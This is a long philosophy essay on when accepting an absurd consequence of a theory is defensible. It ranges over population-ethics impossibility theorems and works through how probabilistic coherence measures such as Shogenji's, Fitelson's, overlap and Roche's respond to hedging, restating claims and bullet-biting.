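Most people think something is wrong with these characters. In a 2009 paper defending the man with the Tuesday exception, Sharon Street replied that they make no mistake if they really are coherent. On her view, a person's reasons depend on what follows from that person's own values. She argues that the verdict seems absurd partly because we fail to imagine the cases fully. A perfectly coherent Caligula would be very unlike any human being, but we picture an ordinary cruel man, who must have other values.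 Other people would still have every reason to stop him.

*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a reply to Street, considers the version in which the man's preferences change at midnight, so that when Tuesday comes he regrets having scheduled an agonizing operation. As Street pointed out, his earlier and later selves then work against each other, with the earlier ones scheming to make the Tuesday self suffer. Even if his preferences are coherent at each moment, it is hard to call his life as a whole coherent.

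Street bites a bullet in her reply, but this isn't obviously a cheap move, because she offers both a general theory of reasons and an account of why its consequence seems wrong. Still, her reply doesn't help an assessor who wants to use coherence as a measure of quality. If Caligula is mistaken, his coherence score doesn't show it. If he isn't, he and a kind person can get the same score, and the assessor needs some other reason to prefer either.

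An assessor could require simplicity as well as consistency. That would count against the Tuesday exception, which looks arbitrary, but not against Caligula, whose single aim is simpler than the mixture of things that decent people care about.

### What a theory may cost

Although consistency proves little, many philosophers think it would be too strict to reject every theory with an absurd consequence. David Lewis, in the introduction to the first volume of his *Philosophical Papers* (1983), held that counterexamples almost never refute a philosophical theory conclusively. Its defenders can keep the theory if they accept its implausible consequences. Philosophers can often agree on what those consequences are, and may still disagree about whether the theory is good enough to justify accepting them.

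Lewis himself believed that every way a world could be is a way that some world is, and that these other worlds, including some with talking donkeys, are as real as ours. He admitted that this conflicts badly with common sense and counted the conflict against his theory. But he argued that the theory's ability to explain possibility, causation, the content of thought and much else with few basic ideas outweighed this problem. He at least set out both the problem and the benefits, so a reader who weighs them differently can reject his conclusion.

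Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, notes that philosophers give counterexamples different weight in different fields. In the theory of knowledge, a clear counterexample normally leads philosophers to reject a theory, whereas in ethics, utilitarians keep theirs despite the transplant case and many others like it. Unless something about the cases justifies this difference, somebody is making a mistake, and he thinks it is usually the stricter fields. He even suggests that knowledge might be justified true belief after all, though he calls this "possible (although perhaps not likely)".

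He judges a philosophical theory by four things:

1. How many intuitions about cases it contradicts, and how strong they are. Obscure or fantastic cases count for less.
2. Whether it has unacceptable theoretical consequences. A definition of a good decision on which the best choice changes when someone merely redescribes the options would be unacceptable, even if it matched more of our intuitions about cases than its rivals did.
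3. Whether it picks out something theoretically significant. Biologists who stopped counting whales as fish overruled a natural judgment for this reason.
4. Whether it is simple.

This partly answers the worry that an argument is only as strong as the intuitions behind its premises. A theory can also gain support from the range of judgments it organizes and how simply it does so. Weatherson thinks, though, that a theory may revise our judgments but not overturn nearly all of them. He mentions the theory that a person knows something whenever it is true and the person exists, which is very systematic but gets almost every case of ignorance wrong.

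He also describes a bad defense, which is to claim that all the counterexamples must rest on mistaken intuitions because the theory is true. This is the clearest case of cheap bullet-biting, because the same defense works equally well for any theory and so can't support a particular one.

A better defense explains why people mistakenly find the consequence absurd. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle thought that a morally neutral act, such as scratching one's head, is neither voluntary nor involuntary. Paul Grice explained this impression with a theory of conversation. People seldom call an act voluntary unless something about it is suspect, so calling a head-scratch voluntary sounds odd even though it is true. Grice's theory also explains many other features of conversation, and he did not invent it to save a definition of "voluntary".

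*Is Knowledge Justified True Belief?* examines Weatherson's defense of the view that knowledge is justified true belief, adds a new defense, and still concludes that the view is false.

Timothy Williamson, in *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* (2024), compares adjusting a theory to fit every counterexample with overfitting in statistics. Suppose ten measurements scatter around a straight line because the instrument is imprecise. A sufficiently complicated curve will pass through all ten points exactly, but it will predict the eleventh badly because it follows the instrument's errors. Williamson argues that philosophers make the same mistake when they add a clause to a theory for each judgment that conflicts with it. Some of those judgments come from heuristics, quick mental rules that work well in most circumstances and fail in others. A simple theory that conflicts with a few of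 our judgments may therefore be closer to the truth than a complicated one that fits them all.

One weakness of the comparison is that a statistician can test a curve on new data, whereas a philosopher's new data are more intuitions, which may come from the same faulty heuristic. A data point that doesn't fit can also be important, as when small irregularities in Mercury's orbit turned out to be evidence against Newton's theory of gravity. So anyone who uses Williamson's argument to dismiss a particular judgment needs some reason to think that judgment is noise.

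A debunking explanation tries to give a reason to distrust an intuition by tracing it to a source that would have produced it whether or not it was true. In population ethics, the source most often proposed is our poor grasp of large numbers. John Broome argued in *Weighing Lives* (2004) that nobody's intuitions about very large numbers deserve trust. William Desvousges and colleagues found evidence of this weakness in the early 1990s, when they asked people what they would pay to prevent birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000.

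If people respond so little to a hundredfold increase in birds, they may also fail to appreciate how much good there is in an enormous population of barely good lives. This would explain why the Repugnant Conclusion seems false even if it is true. But it doesn't explain why claim 4 would seem true if it were false, because that claim compares only 100 people with 200. Anyone who rejects claim 4 needs another explanation for its appeal, or must admit to having none.

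Eric Schwitzgebel defends some tolerance for absurdity on broader grounds. In *The Weirdness of the World* (2024) and other work, he argues that every well-developed theory of how minds relate to the material world is bizarre, meaning that it conflicts with common sense. Materialists have trouble avoiding the conclusion that a large, organized group such as the United States might be conscious. Dualists, who believe in immaterial minds, have to say which animals have them, and must either draw a sharp line somewhere in the animal kingdom or attribute immaterial minds to very simple animals. Idealists hold that the material world depends on minds. Schwitzgebel suspects that common sense is incoherent on these matters, so that no coherent theory could respect all of it.

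His claim rests on a survey of theories, not a proof, so a future theory might not be bizarre. If he is right, though, "your theory is bizarre" is a poor objection from someone whose own theory is equally bizarre. One theory could still be more bizarre than another, or bizarre in more places.

### Are intuitions evidence?

All of this assumes that an absurd consequence counts against a theory to some degree. That is the common understanding of ethics, and Bedke's *Intuitionism in Ethics* opens by asking what philosophical ethics would be without intuitions. Herok's *Intuitions are never used as evidence in ethics* (2023) argues that this understanding misdescribes what ethicists do.

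He denies only that philosophers offer the fact that a claim seems true as public evidence that it is true. He agrees that they often start from premises that happen to be intuitive, and that vivid cases help to clarify and persuade. But if they treated intuitiveness as evidence, some of them should write "this is intuitive, therefore it is so", and he finds that they give other reasons. In Plato's *Republic*, for example, Socrates objects to the idea that justice is telling the truth and paying back what one has received, because it would be wrong to return weapons to a friend who has gone mad. The text supports this judgment by adding that friends owe it to their friends to do them good and not harm, so it does not rely only on the judgment being obvious.

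Herok compares intuition to a detective's hunch, which tells her where to search, though at the trial she presents fingerprints and witnesses. Nevin Climenhaga had argued that if intuitions were not evidence, it would be a strange coincidence that respected theories mostly agree with them. On Herok's account, they agree because philosophers look hardest for reasons for the claims that already attract them.

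Herok (2024), in *Biting the bullet*, argues that philosophers dismiss intuitions so routinely, by biting bullets, that they cannot be treating them as evidence. One may object that people can dismiss some evidence and rely on the rest. Herok describes eight theories of how this could work and argues that none fits three well-known examples of bullet-biting: Michael Tooley's defense of infanticide, John Taurek's argument against the idea that numbers count in morality, and David Benatar's argument that coming into existence is always a harm.

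Benatar concludes that humanity should die out. He reasons from an asymmetry in which the absence of pain is good even if nobody enjoys that absence, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody misses out. He supports this partly by claiming that we have no duty to create happy people for their sake. Herok reports Benatar as saying that he starts from such claims because they are widely accepted, but that wide acceptance is no reason to think them true. Torbjörn Tännsjö, a utilitarian, does think that adding people with lives worth living fulfills a duty. He explains why this seems false to many readers, but does not argue that their reaction is weak evidence against it.

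Herok's argument is limited because authors leave much unsaid, and he concedes that his test for tacit reliance on intuition, which involves imagining how a debate would go, is far from perfect. Describing what philosophers do also doesn't settle what they should do, since intuitions might be good evidence even if philosophers neglect to cite them.

If Herok is right, critics could no longer refute a theory just by pointing out that its consequence seems absurd. But they could still offer any reasons behind that impression, and a bullet-biter would have to answer them. Someone who accepted that the weapons should go back to the madman would still have to answer Socrates about what friends owe each other, and "I don't share your intuition" wouldn't do that. Herok also quotes Thomas Nagel's advice that an apparently knockdown argument for an unacceptable conclusion probably contains an error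 nobody has found yet. Herok reads this as telling philosophers to keep looking for the error, and a philosopher who quickly accepts the conclusion stops looking.

### When every theory has an absurd consequence

In population ethics there is a proof that some unwelcome result is unavoidable. The four population claims already conflict, but an author can escape that conflict fairly comfortably by denying claim 1. Gustaf Arrhenius has proved a series of theorems that replace such claims with weaker conditions, which are harder to deny. One of them, in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011), uses five. In rough form, and other things being equal:

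1. Egalitarian dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.
2. General non-extreme priority: a slight gain for one person does not outweigh the difference between very high and barely positive welfare for a large enough number of others.
3. Non-elitism: making one of the best-off people slightly worse off can be justified if it raises enough worse-off people to the same level.
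4. Weak non-sadism: there is some number of people with lives worse than nothing such that adding any number of people with positive welfare would be at least as good as adding them.
5. Weak quality addition: there is some population with excellent lives, and some group with terrible ones, such that adding the first is at least as good as adding the second together with any number of lives barely worth living.

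Arrhenius proved that no transitive ranking of populations satisfies all five conditions. The proof resembles the puzzle about A, A+ and B but is longer. Each condition requires certain rankings, and together with transitivity these lead to a contradiction. Calling two populations incomparable doesn't help, because that violates a condition that requires one to be at least as good as the other.

Simple theories break different conditions, as these illustrative figures show.

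| Theory | Condition it violates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize total welfare | Weak quality addition | Adding 100 people at level −10 and 20,001 at level 0.1 contributes 1,000.1, which beats adding 100 people at level 10 |
| Maximize average welfare | Weak non-sadism | With a million people at level 10, adding 1,000 at level −10 leaves an average of 9.98, but adding a million at level 2 leaves an average of 6 |
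| Critical level of 5 | Weak non-sadism | Adding 1,000 people at level −10 changes the score by −15,000, but adding 5,001 at level 2 changes it by −15,003 |
| One life above some threshold outweighs any number below it | Non-elitism | One life just above the threshold and a million far below it beat a million and one lives just below it |

Changing the numbers doesn't solve the problem for these theories. On the critical-level view, for instance, adding any number of people in torment is better than adding a large enough number of people at level 2.

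Because of the theorem, penalizing all bullet-biting would push authors back toward hedging. Suppose an assessor subtracts a point for each of the five conditions that a view violates. Every author who ranks populations consistently loses at least one point, while an author who declines to rank them, and doesn't say which condition is false, loses none. Any score that penalizes giving up initial judgments, as the faithfulness term in some formal models of reflective equilibrium does, therefore needs to credit what an author gained in exchange. It is also fair to ask critics who reject a theory over one absurd consequence which consequence they would accept instead.

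Something like this reasoning has persuaded many specialists. In 2021 Stéphane Zuber and 28 other philosophers and economists, including Tännsjö and Broome, published a joint statement, *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* They agreed that implying the Repugnant Conclusion is not enough to show that a theory is inadequate, citing the impossibility results and doubts about intuitions of this kind. They favor different theories and did not claim that the Repugnant Conclusion is true. Their agreement is evidence that experts no longer treat this consequence as disqualifying, but it is not a reason to stop counting the consequence against a theory.

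All these arguments for accepting an absurd consequence assume that a systematic theory is worth having. Matthieu Queloz questions that for ethics in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (2025). He examines the hope that language models can fill gaps and correct errors in their training data because truths fit together. He grants that this may work for facts about the physical world, where one truth is a guide to others. But he draws on philosophers who argue that normative truths, those about what matters and what people ought to do, are largely unsystematic. For example, liberty and equality may both be valuable even if no principle entails both or determines how to trade them off. To the extent that this is right, models can't use coherence to find missing normative truths, and people have to deliberate more themselves.

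If Queloz is right, a bullet-biter who rejects a judgment because it doesn't fit the system may be rejecting a truth. This weakens the appeal to simplicity in Lewis, Weatherson and Williamson, at least for ethics. Two real values can conflict, but the four population claims still can't all be true, because together they imply that B is both better than A and not better than A. Even someone who doesn't require ethics to be systematic has to reject one of them.

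### Telling the cases apart

Suppose two authors accept the Repugnant Conclusion. One rejected the fourth population claim because the four conflict. The other had a separate argument that doesn't rely on comparing A, A+ and B. It starts from an objection to the average view that Parfit reported. On that view, the value of having a child today depends on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, because their welfare affects the average across history. Their welfare seems irrelevant to that. If it is, the value of adding a person shouldn't depend on people whom the addition doesn't affect, which fits the total view.

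The second author has support for the theory that doesn't depend on the puzzle. This support isn't conclusive, because the critical-level view also makes the Egyptians irrelevant, so the argument counts against the average view but doesn't favor the total view over the critical-level one. But it gives critics something to examine besides the author's willingness to accept the result.

The authors may also differ in how they explain the intuition they reject. "People are biased" is too easy, because it applies to any judgment that an author finds inconvenient. Grice's explanation of the head-scratch is better because it rests on a theory with other uses and predicts when the mistake will occur. An explanation should also not undermine the author's own premises. An author who distrusts all intuitions about populations loses the reason for believing claims 1 and 2, and therefore the argument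 for the Repugnant Conclusion. If no explanation is available yet, an author can still reasonably accept the conclusion when the support for the theory is strong enough, but should count the unexplained intuition as evidence against the theory.

Whether accepting an absurd consequence is honest also depends on whether the author accepts what else follows. The total view implies that adding people in torment can be an improvement if enough barely good lives come with them. An author who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion because of that view but rejects this further result has to say where the view stops applying. The transplant case raises the same issue, and a comment on *A Policy for Biting Bullets* points out that it isn't a remote possibility, since people regularly die while waiting for organs. Someone who accepts the killing in a seminar but condemns any surgeon who would do it owes an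 explanation, though there may be a good one. Another commenter notes that people would avoid medical care if doctors might harm them, so a utilitarian can argue that a policy of such killings would do more harm than good. In that case the theory doesn't recommend the policy, and the utilitarian doesn't have to accept it.

An assessor can examine whether accepting an absurd consequence affects an author's later answers. Sincerity is a poor substitute for this check. Herok mentions the philosopher William Lycan, who wrote that he would not bet even $10 on a doctrine he "would kill and die for" in his publications, though he may still have argued for it well. And a language model can print "I accept that consequence" as easily as any other sentence. One way to check is to give an author the same conflict in different orders, with the absurd conclusion first in one version and the premises first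 in another. An author who always gives up whichever claim comes last is removing contradictions as they arise and has no view about which claim is false.

Carrying a conclusion through is not enough to make accepting it honest. Gibbard's Caligula and Kelly and McGrath's believer in random killing would both accept every further consequence of their views and give the same answers whatever order the questions came in. But the believer in random killing has no reason for the starting judgment that is independent of the rest of the view, and more consistency would not supply one.

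## Which probabilistic measures of coherence penalize these moves?

Because even the believer in random killing can pass a consistency check, an assessor might also score how well claims support one another. Philosophers have proposed several probabilistic formulas for this since the late 1990s. An author who weakens two claims, or accepts an unlikely consequence, changes the probabilities in the formula. Whether the score then rises or falls depends on which formula the assessor uses.

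### Four measures

The earlier flu example illustrates the formulas. Flu and fever each have a probability of 0.5, and 80 percent of flu patients have a fever. The probability of having both, P(A∧B), is therefore 0.4, and the probability of having at least one, P(A∨B), is 0.6.

In 1999 Tomoji Shogenji proposed dividing the probability that both claims are true by what that probability would be if the claims had no bearing on each other:

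S(A, B) = P(A∧B) / (P(A) × P(B)).

Flu and fever score 0.4/0.25 = 1.6. A score of 1 is neutral, and a higher score means each claim makes the other more likely. The score has no maximum.

David Glass and Erik Olsson independently proposed a measure of relative overlap:

O(A, B) = P(A∧B) / P(A∨B).

Flu and fever score 0.67. Claims that exclude each other score 0, and claims that are true in exactly the same cases score 1.

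Branden Fitelson's measure averages the support that each claim gives the other. The support that B gives A is

F(A, B) = [P(B|A) − P(B|¬A)] / [P(B|A) + P(B|¬A)],

where P(B|A) is the probability of B if A is true and P(B|¬A) is its probability if A is false. Fever supports flu to degree (0.8 − 0.2)/(0.8 + 0.2) = 0.6. Flu supports fever to the same degree, so the average is also 0.6. The scale runs from −1 to 1, with 0 as the neutral point, and a consistent claim gives the full support of 1 to anything it entails.

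Roche (2013), in *Coherence and probability*, kept the averaging but replaced Fitelson's formula for support with a plain conditional probability:

R(A, B) = [P(A|B) + P(B|A)] / 2.

Flu and fever score 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1 whose natural neutral point is 0.5.

Shogenji's measure extends easily to larger sets by multiplying more probabilities, and the overlap measure does so by including more claims in the "and" and the "or". Roche's measure and the corrected version of Fitelson's compare every group of claims with every group that shares no member with it. That takes 12 comparisons for three claims, 50 for four and about 3.5 billion for 20, so nobody could apply them in full to a philosophical book.

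### Agreement and striking agreement

Glass (2005), in *Problems with Priors in Probabilistic Measures of Coherence*, discusses an example by Luc Bovens and Olsson involving a roulette wheel with 100 numbers. In one scenario, Joe says that the winning number is 49 or 50, and Amy says that it is 50 or 51. In another, Joe says that it is from 1 to 70, and Amy says that it is from 31 to 100. The four measures do not all agree on which pair of claims is more coherent.

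If coherence is agreement, the vague pair is more coherent, because a larger share of the numbers that either person allows are allowed by both. It scores higher on the overlap measure (0.40 against 0.33) and on Roche's (0.57 against 0.50). But the specific pair's agreement is more striking, because two people guessing would rarely come so close. The specific pair scores higher on Shogenji's measure (25 against 0.82) and on Fitelson's (0.96 against −0.27).

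The two striking-agreement measures depend heavily on prior probabilities, meaning the probabilities of the claims before anyone asserts them. In Glass's example, A is the claim that a six-sided die will come up 2, and B is the claim that it will come up 2 or 4. The pair scores 3 on Shogenji's measure and 5/6 on Fitelson's. With a twelve-sided die, the scores rise to 6 and 11/12, although A still entails B and A still has a probability of 1/2 given B. The overlap score is 1/2 for both dice. Glass thinks a measure of agreement should stay the same in such a case, and he defends overlap as a measure of agreement.

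Adding faces to the die is like adding silly answers to a list of possibilities to make a claim seem informative. The extra faces also lower the prior probability of the author's claims, which makes the agreement between those claims look more striking.

Hartmann and Trpin (2023) argue in *Why Coherence Matters* that pure agreement has its own difficulty, using the example of a party. In the first version, Mr. A is 90 percent likely to attend. Ms. B tends to avoid him, so she is 90 percent likely to come if he stays away but only 60 percent if he comes. In the second version, he is 10 percent likely to attend, and she is 50 percent likely to come if he does and 10 percent if he doesn't. The reports "he came" and "she came" seem to fit together better in the second version, where his presence makes hers more likely. But overlap is higher in the first, at 0.55 against 0.26, because both people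 were likely to come anyway.

Hartmann and Trpin therefore divide the overlap by what it would be if the claims kept their probabilities but were independent. Their measure gives the first version 0.93 and the second 4.25, where 1 is neutral. No measure is likely to settle the matter for everyone. Schippers shows in *Probabilistic measures of coherence* that no one measure can meet all of a small number of reasonable requirements, and argues for accepting more than one kind.

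### Two hedged claims

Suppose one of ten equally likely suspects committed a theft. Claim A is that the thief is suspect 1 or 2, and claim B is that the thief is suspect 2 or 3. Each has a probability of 0.2. Both are true only if suspect 2 did it, so P(A∧B) is 0.1.

The author now hedges by adding "or it was one of suspects 4 to 9" to both claims. The added clause has a probability of 0.6 and is incompatible with both original claims. Each weakened claim has a probability of 0.8, the probability that both are true is 0.7, and the probability that at least one is true is 0.9. A philosopher might similarly end two theses with "unless the whole question is confused".

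The author can also add suspect 10 to the clause, which turns the claims into "anyone but suspect 3" and "anyone but suspect 1". Finally, the author can say twice, in different words, that one of the ten did it, which everybody already knew.

| Measure | Original claims | Clause of 0.6 | Clause of 0.7 | Two tautologies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shogenji | 2.50 | 1.09 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Fitelson | 0.60 | 0.27 | −0.06 | 1.00 |
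| Overlap | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Roche | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Shogenji's measure penalizes the hedge because it compares how often the claims are true together with how often they would be if they were independent, and two independent claims that are each 80 percent likely would often both be true. Hartmann and Trpin's measure also penalizes the hedge, with the score falling from 3 to 1.17. The overlap measure and Roche's measure reward the hedge at every step, because each weakened claim is likely to be true whether or not it is related to the other. Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measure of content falls from 0.8 for each original claim to 0.2 for each weakened claim, and is 0 for a tautology.

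Fitelson's measure penalizes the hedge until both claims become tautologies. With the larger clause, at least one of the two claims must be true, so learning that one is true makes the other slightly less likely, and the score is negative. But two tautologies entail each other, and the measure's special rule for entailment gives them the highest possible score. An author could therefore still raise the score by hedging until the claims are empty. An assessor might exclude tautologies from scoring, but would first have to recognize them, and philosophical truisms are rarely as obvious as "it will rain or it won't".

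Roche argues for his kind of measure with an example from Mark Siebel, in which there are ten murder suspects. Two have committed robbery but not pickpocketing, two pickpocketing but not robbery, and six both. "The murderer is a robber" and "the murderer is a pickpocket" seem to fit together well, since most of the suspects are both. Roche's measure gives the pair 0.75, whereas Fitelson's gives it −0.14, because each claim makes the other slightly less likely. Roche concludes that Fitelson's measure handles such cases badly.

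The same feature lets unrelated claims score well. Suppose it is 90 percent likely that a certain bridge will still be standing next year and 90 percent likely that a certain novel has more than 200 pages. Together, these claims score 0.9 on Roche's measure and 0.82 on overlap, but they are exactly neutral on Shogenji's and Fitelson's. An author who wanted a high score on Roche's measure could fill a view with safe claims about unrelated subjects.

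People may also be inclined to score views this way. Koscholke and Jekel (2017), in *Probabilistic coherence measures*, gave participants test cases from the philosophical literature and found that Roche's measure best matched their coherence judgments. Those cases were not hedged philosophical theories, so the result only gives a reason to check whether human graders reward hedging.

Overlap also gives authors a reason to leave claims out. Adding a claim to a set can't raise the probability that all its claims are true (the top of the fraction) or lower the probability that at least one is (the bottom), so, as Hartmann and Trpin point out, a new claim can never increase the score. They consider this implausible. "Tweety is a bird" and "Tweety lives on the ground" fit together poorly until someone adds that Tweety is a penguin, which explains how both can be true. Adding that explanation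 can't raise the overlap score, so an author who deletes it never lowers the score. Some later versions of overlap average the scores of smaller groups of claims, which allows a good explanation to raise the total.

### An absurd consequence

Suppose a theory T, with a prior probability of 0.02, entails X. Then P(T∧X) = P(T), so Shogenji's formula reduces to 1/P(X). The pair scores 20 if X seems absurd and has a prior of 0.05, but only 1.11 if X is a commonplace with a prior of 0.9.

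But an author who has derived the absurd consequence cannot swap it for a commonplace one. The realistic alternative is to deny X and therefore deny T. Including that option gives the following scores.

| Measure | Accept T and absurd X | Accept T and commonplace X | Deny T and absurd X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shogenji | 20.00 | 1.11 | 1.02 |
| Fitelson | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Overlap | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.97 |
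| Roche | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.98 |

The theory scores higher on all four measures with an absurd consequence than with a commonplace one, although its probability is 0.02 in both columns. A commonplace consequence is often true even when the theory is false, so it has little connection with the theory, whereas an absurd one would be hard to explain without the theory.

This makes some sense. If a physical theory predicts a strange result that no rival predicts, the theory and the result fit together very well, and observing the result would be strong evidence for the theory. But the observation provides that support, and the coherence score is just as high before anyone has looked. A philosopher who accepts an absurd consequence usually has nothing comparable to observe. The formulas also don't distinguish between a consequence that is improbable because it is very specific and one that is improbable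 because it seems plainly wrong.

The measures rank the options differently when the choice is between accepting the consequence and rejecting the theory. Shogenji's and Fitelson's score biting the bullet higher. Overlap and Roche's score denying both the theory and the consequence higher, because the denial of an improbable claim is probably true. They favor hedges for the same reason, and they would also favor denying a daring but correct theory, so their ranking doesn't reflect good judgment about absurdity. Shogenji's measure therefore discourages hedging and encourages bullet-biting, while overlap and Roche's do the reverse when rejecting the theory is an option.

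An absurd consequence does limit how probable a theory can be, because a theory is never more probable than anything it entails. If one of its consequences has probability 0.05, the theory's probability is at most 0.05. An assessor who considered the theory's probability as well as its coherence would notice this limit. But if assessors scored theories mainly on probability, authors would again do best with tautologies.

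### Who sets the probabilities?

These calculations hold the priors fixed. The assessor assigns probabilities to T and X before the author decides what to accept, and the author cannot change them to improve the view's score.

If adopting the view can change the probabilities, the results are odd. Suppose the author finds a good explanation of why people mistakenly think X absurd, as Grice did for the head-scratch, and persuades everyone that X deserves a probability of 0.9. This is an honest defense of the theory, but it reduces the Shogenji score from 20 to 1.11. An author who cares only about the score should insist that X is even more absurd than people thought. If X's probability falls to 0.02, the same as the theory's, then X is true only when T is. The Shogenji score rises to 50, and the other three measures reach their maximum of 1.

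It is also unclear what the priors should be in philosophy. Roche assigns a probability of 1 to every necessary truth and 0 to every necessary falsehood, while admitting that this skips over hard questions. If each of the four population claims is either necessarily true or necessarily false, its probability is 1 or 0. On Shogenji's measure, any set of necessary truths then scores 1, and a set with a necessary falsehood has no score because the formula divides by zero. Roche's measure gives any set of necessary truths the maximum score. To use either measure, the assessor would need to know which philosophical claims are true before calculating anything.

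A more useful prior would reflect the uncertainty of informed people who have not made up their minds. They would have to judge combinations of claims as well as single ones, since all four formulas use the probability that the claims are all true. People who already find a theory attractive will probably find its consequences less absurd, so the result can depend heavily on who is chosen.

### Gaining coherence by restating

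An author can raise a coherence score without new evidence by changing the prior. Moretti and Akiba show in *Probabilistic Measures of Coherence and the Problem of Belief Individuation* that purely logical reasoning can also raise it. They propose that a set of beliefs should become more or less coherent only when the believer adds or drops information. Shogenji's measure, Fitelson's measure and the overlap measure all break this rule.

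In the theft example, "suspect 1 or 2" and "suspect 2 or 3" together imply that suspect 2 did it. The author could express the same information as "suspect 2" and "suspect 1 or 2". Each pair follows from the other, so they differ only in how they divide the information into claims. But switching to the second pair doubles the Shogenji score from 2.5 to 5 and raises overlap from 0.33 to 0.50, Fitelson's measure from 0.60 to 0.90 and Roche's from 0.50 to 0.75.

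A bullet-biter can similarly raise their score by listing a consequence as a separate claim. Someone who holds the first three population claims adds no new commitment by also stating that B is better than A. The scores below again give equal weight to the 15 possible combinations of true and false.

| Measure | Claims 1, 2 and 3 | The same, plus "B is better than A" |
|---|---|---|
| Shogenji | 0.66 | 1.23 |
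| Fitelson | −0.16 | 0.06 |
| Overlap | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Roche | 0.33 | 0.39 |

On Shogenji's and Fitelson's measures, the view goes from incoherent to coherent. The exact figures depend on the weights, but adding a consequence X always multiplies Shogenji's score by 1/P(X). An author can therefore raise that score by listing more consequences, and the least plausible ones raise it most.

Shogenji replies, as do Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, that coherence depends on the sources of claims as well as their content. A claim that someone merely derived from other claims is not a further source of information, so it shouldn't count separately. Moretti and Akiba doubt that a notion of coherence limited in this way matters much. Even if the reply succeeds, an assessor who uses it has to find out which claims an author holds independently. This is difficult in philosophy, because an author can easily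 come to find a derived conclusion intuitive and present it as a separate judgment.

Shogenji's measure and overlap both give 0 to the contradictory view that keeps all four population claims. They would also give 0 to a view of 100 claims whose only contradiction is between two of them. An author who finds a conflict in a detailed theory therefore can't lower its score on these measures by abandoning the detail.

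Schippers and Siebel (2015), in *Inconsistency as a Touchstone for Coherence Measures*, tested how well measures distinguish more coherent inconsistent sets from less coherent ones. Their example has six equally likely robbery suspects and three witnesses. In one scenario the witnesses name suspects 1 or 2, 2 or 3, and 1 or 3. In the other they name 1 or 2, 3 or 4, and 5 or 6. Neither set of reports can be entirely true, but any two witnesses in the first scenario can both be right, so its reports seem more coherent. Of a dozen approaches in their original form, only an overlap measure that averages over smaller groups gave this result, although Schippers and Siebel show how to repair many of the others. Roche's measure, which has a special rule for claims that exclude each other, gives the four population claims 0.22 with the equal weights above, which is less than the 0.33 for the first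 three alone but not zero.

### Is a more coherent view more likely to be true?

These oddities would be easier to tolerate if a higher coherence score reliably indicated truth. Philosophers call a measure truth-conducive if, other things being equal, a set that scores higher on it is always more likely to be true as a whole.

Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that coherence isn't truth-conducive. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, retells their detective story. A detective has good evidence that a man named Dunnit committed a murder, but a credible witness saw him 200 miles away at the time. The detective then discovers that Dunnit has an identical twin. With the twin added, the detective's beliefs fit together much better. But the larger set contains more claims that could be false, so the probability that all of them are true is lower.

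Shogenji made a related point about specificity, using the example of a very cautious person who believes only things like "some rocks are heavier than others" and "some animals sleep sometimes". These beliefs are almost certainly all true, although they have little to do with one another. Medical science as a whole is highly coherent but almost certainly contains errors. *Why Coherence is not Truth-conducive* (Olsson 2001) gives a numerical example. On Shogenji's measure, two tautologies score 1 and are certain to be true, while two equivalent claims, each with a probability of one in ten, score 10 and are probably false.

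No measure can both penalize hedging and be truth-conducive in this simple sense. Weakening the claims about the theft raises the probability that both are true from 0.1 to 0.7. A measure that gives the weakened pair a lower score therefore ranks the less probable pair as more coherent.

Shogenji replied that such comparisons are unfair, because the vague beliefs were individually more probable. He proposed comparing only sets with the same "total individual strength", which is the product of the separate probabilities of their claims. For such sets, a higher score on his measure implies a higher probability that all the claims are true, because the measure's denominator is this product, which is the same for both sets.

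Olsson objected that Shogenji's result ignores the fact that somebody actually believes the claims in question, which the probabilities should take into account. He also objected that Shogenji's measure itself depends on individual strength, so holding that strength fixed would remove part of what is being tested. Keeping patients' diets the same makes sense in a test of a blood-pressure drug, but not in a test of a way of life that includes a diet. Shogenji eventually concluded that coherence does not bear on the truth of individual beliefs.

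Olsson's first objection also weakens Klein and Warfield's argument. If a third witness reports the twin, we should ask how probable the larger story is given all three reports, not how probable it was beforehand. Bovens and Olsson showed that, when judged this way, a larger and more coherent story can be more probable than the smaller one it extends. This made it more plausible that coherence is truth-conducive. The question became whether any measure of coherence has this property when the witnesses are independent and each has some credibility.

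None does, according to two theorems that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* explains. Bovens and Hartmann (2003) described two sets of three claims, one of which is more likely to be true than the other when the witnesses are fairly unreliable but less likely when they are more reliable. Whichever set a measure ranks as more coherent, we can choose a level of reliability at which that set is less likely to be true. Olsson (2005) considered two witnesses who report the same thing, and showed how to choose the probability that they are reliable so that the more coherent case is less probable.

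A small model in which two witnesses name the same culprit shows how such a reversal happens. Each witness has a certain chance of having seen the crime and otherwise picks a suspect at random. Their agreement scores 10 on Shogenji's measure if there are ten equally likely suspects and 2 if there are two.

| Chance that each witness saw the crime | Probability they are right, ten suspects | Probability they are right, two suspects |
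|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 93 percent | 90 percent |
| 10 percent | 33 percent | 60 percent |

Agreement on one suspect out of ten is the better sign when the witnesses are fairly good, because two people who were guessing would seldom match. Poor witnesses probably were guessing, so it matters more that the accused was an unlikely culprit to start with. A score that ranks the two cases the same way however reliable the witnesses are will be wrong about one of the rows. The overlap measure avoids this example by giving both cases a score of 1. Olsson's theorem doesn't cover overlap, because it applies only to measures that distinguish between such cases, but Bovens and Hartmann's theorem does.

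Michael Huemer defends coherence by rejecting the theorems' definition of independence. Other defenders look for weaker connections between coherence and truth. Staffan Angere ran computer simulations in which a more coherent set was usually also more probable, on almost all the established measures. Hartmann and Trpin report that their own measure tracks truth better than the alternatives, and argue that coherence is probably our best guide to truth when we lack more direct evidence. Olsson and Stefan Schubert found that a high score on some measures can indicate that the witnesses are reliable, at least in a standard case, but Schubert (2012) proved that no measure indicates this in general.

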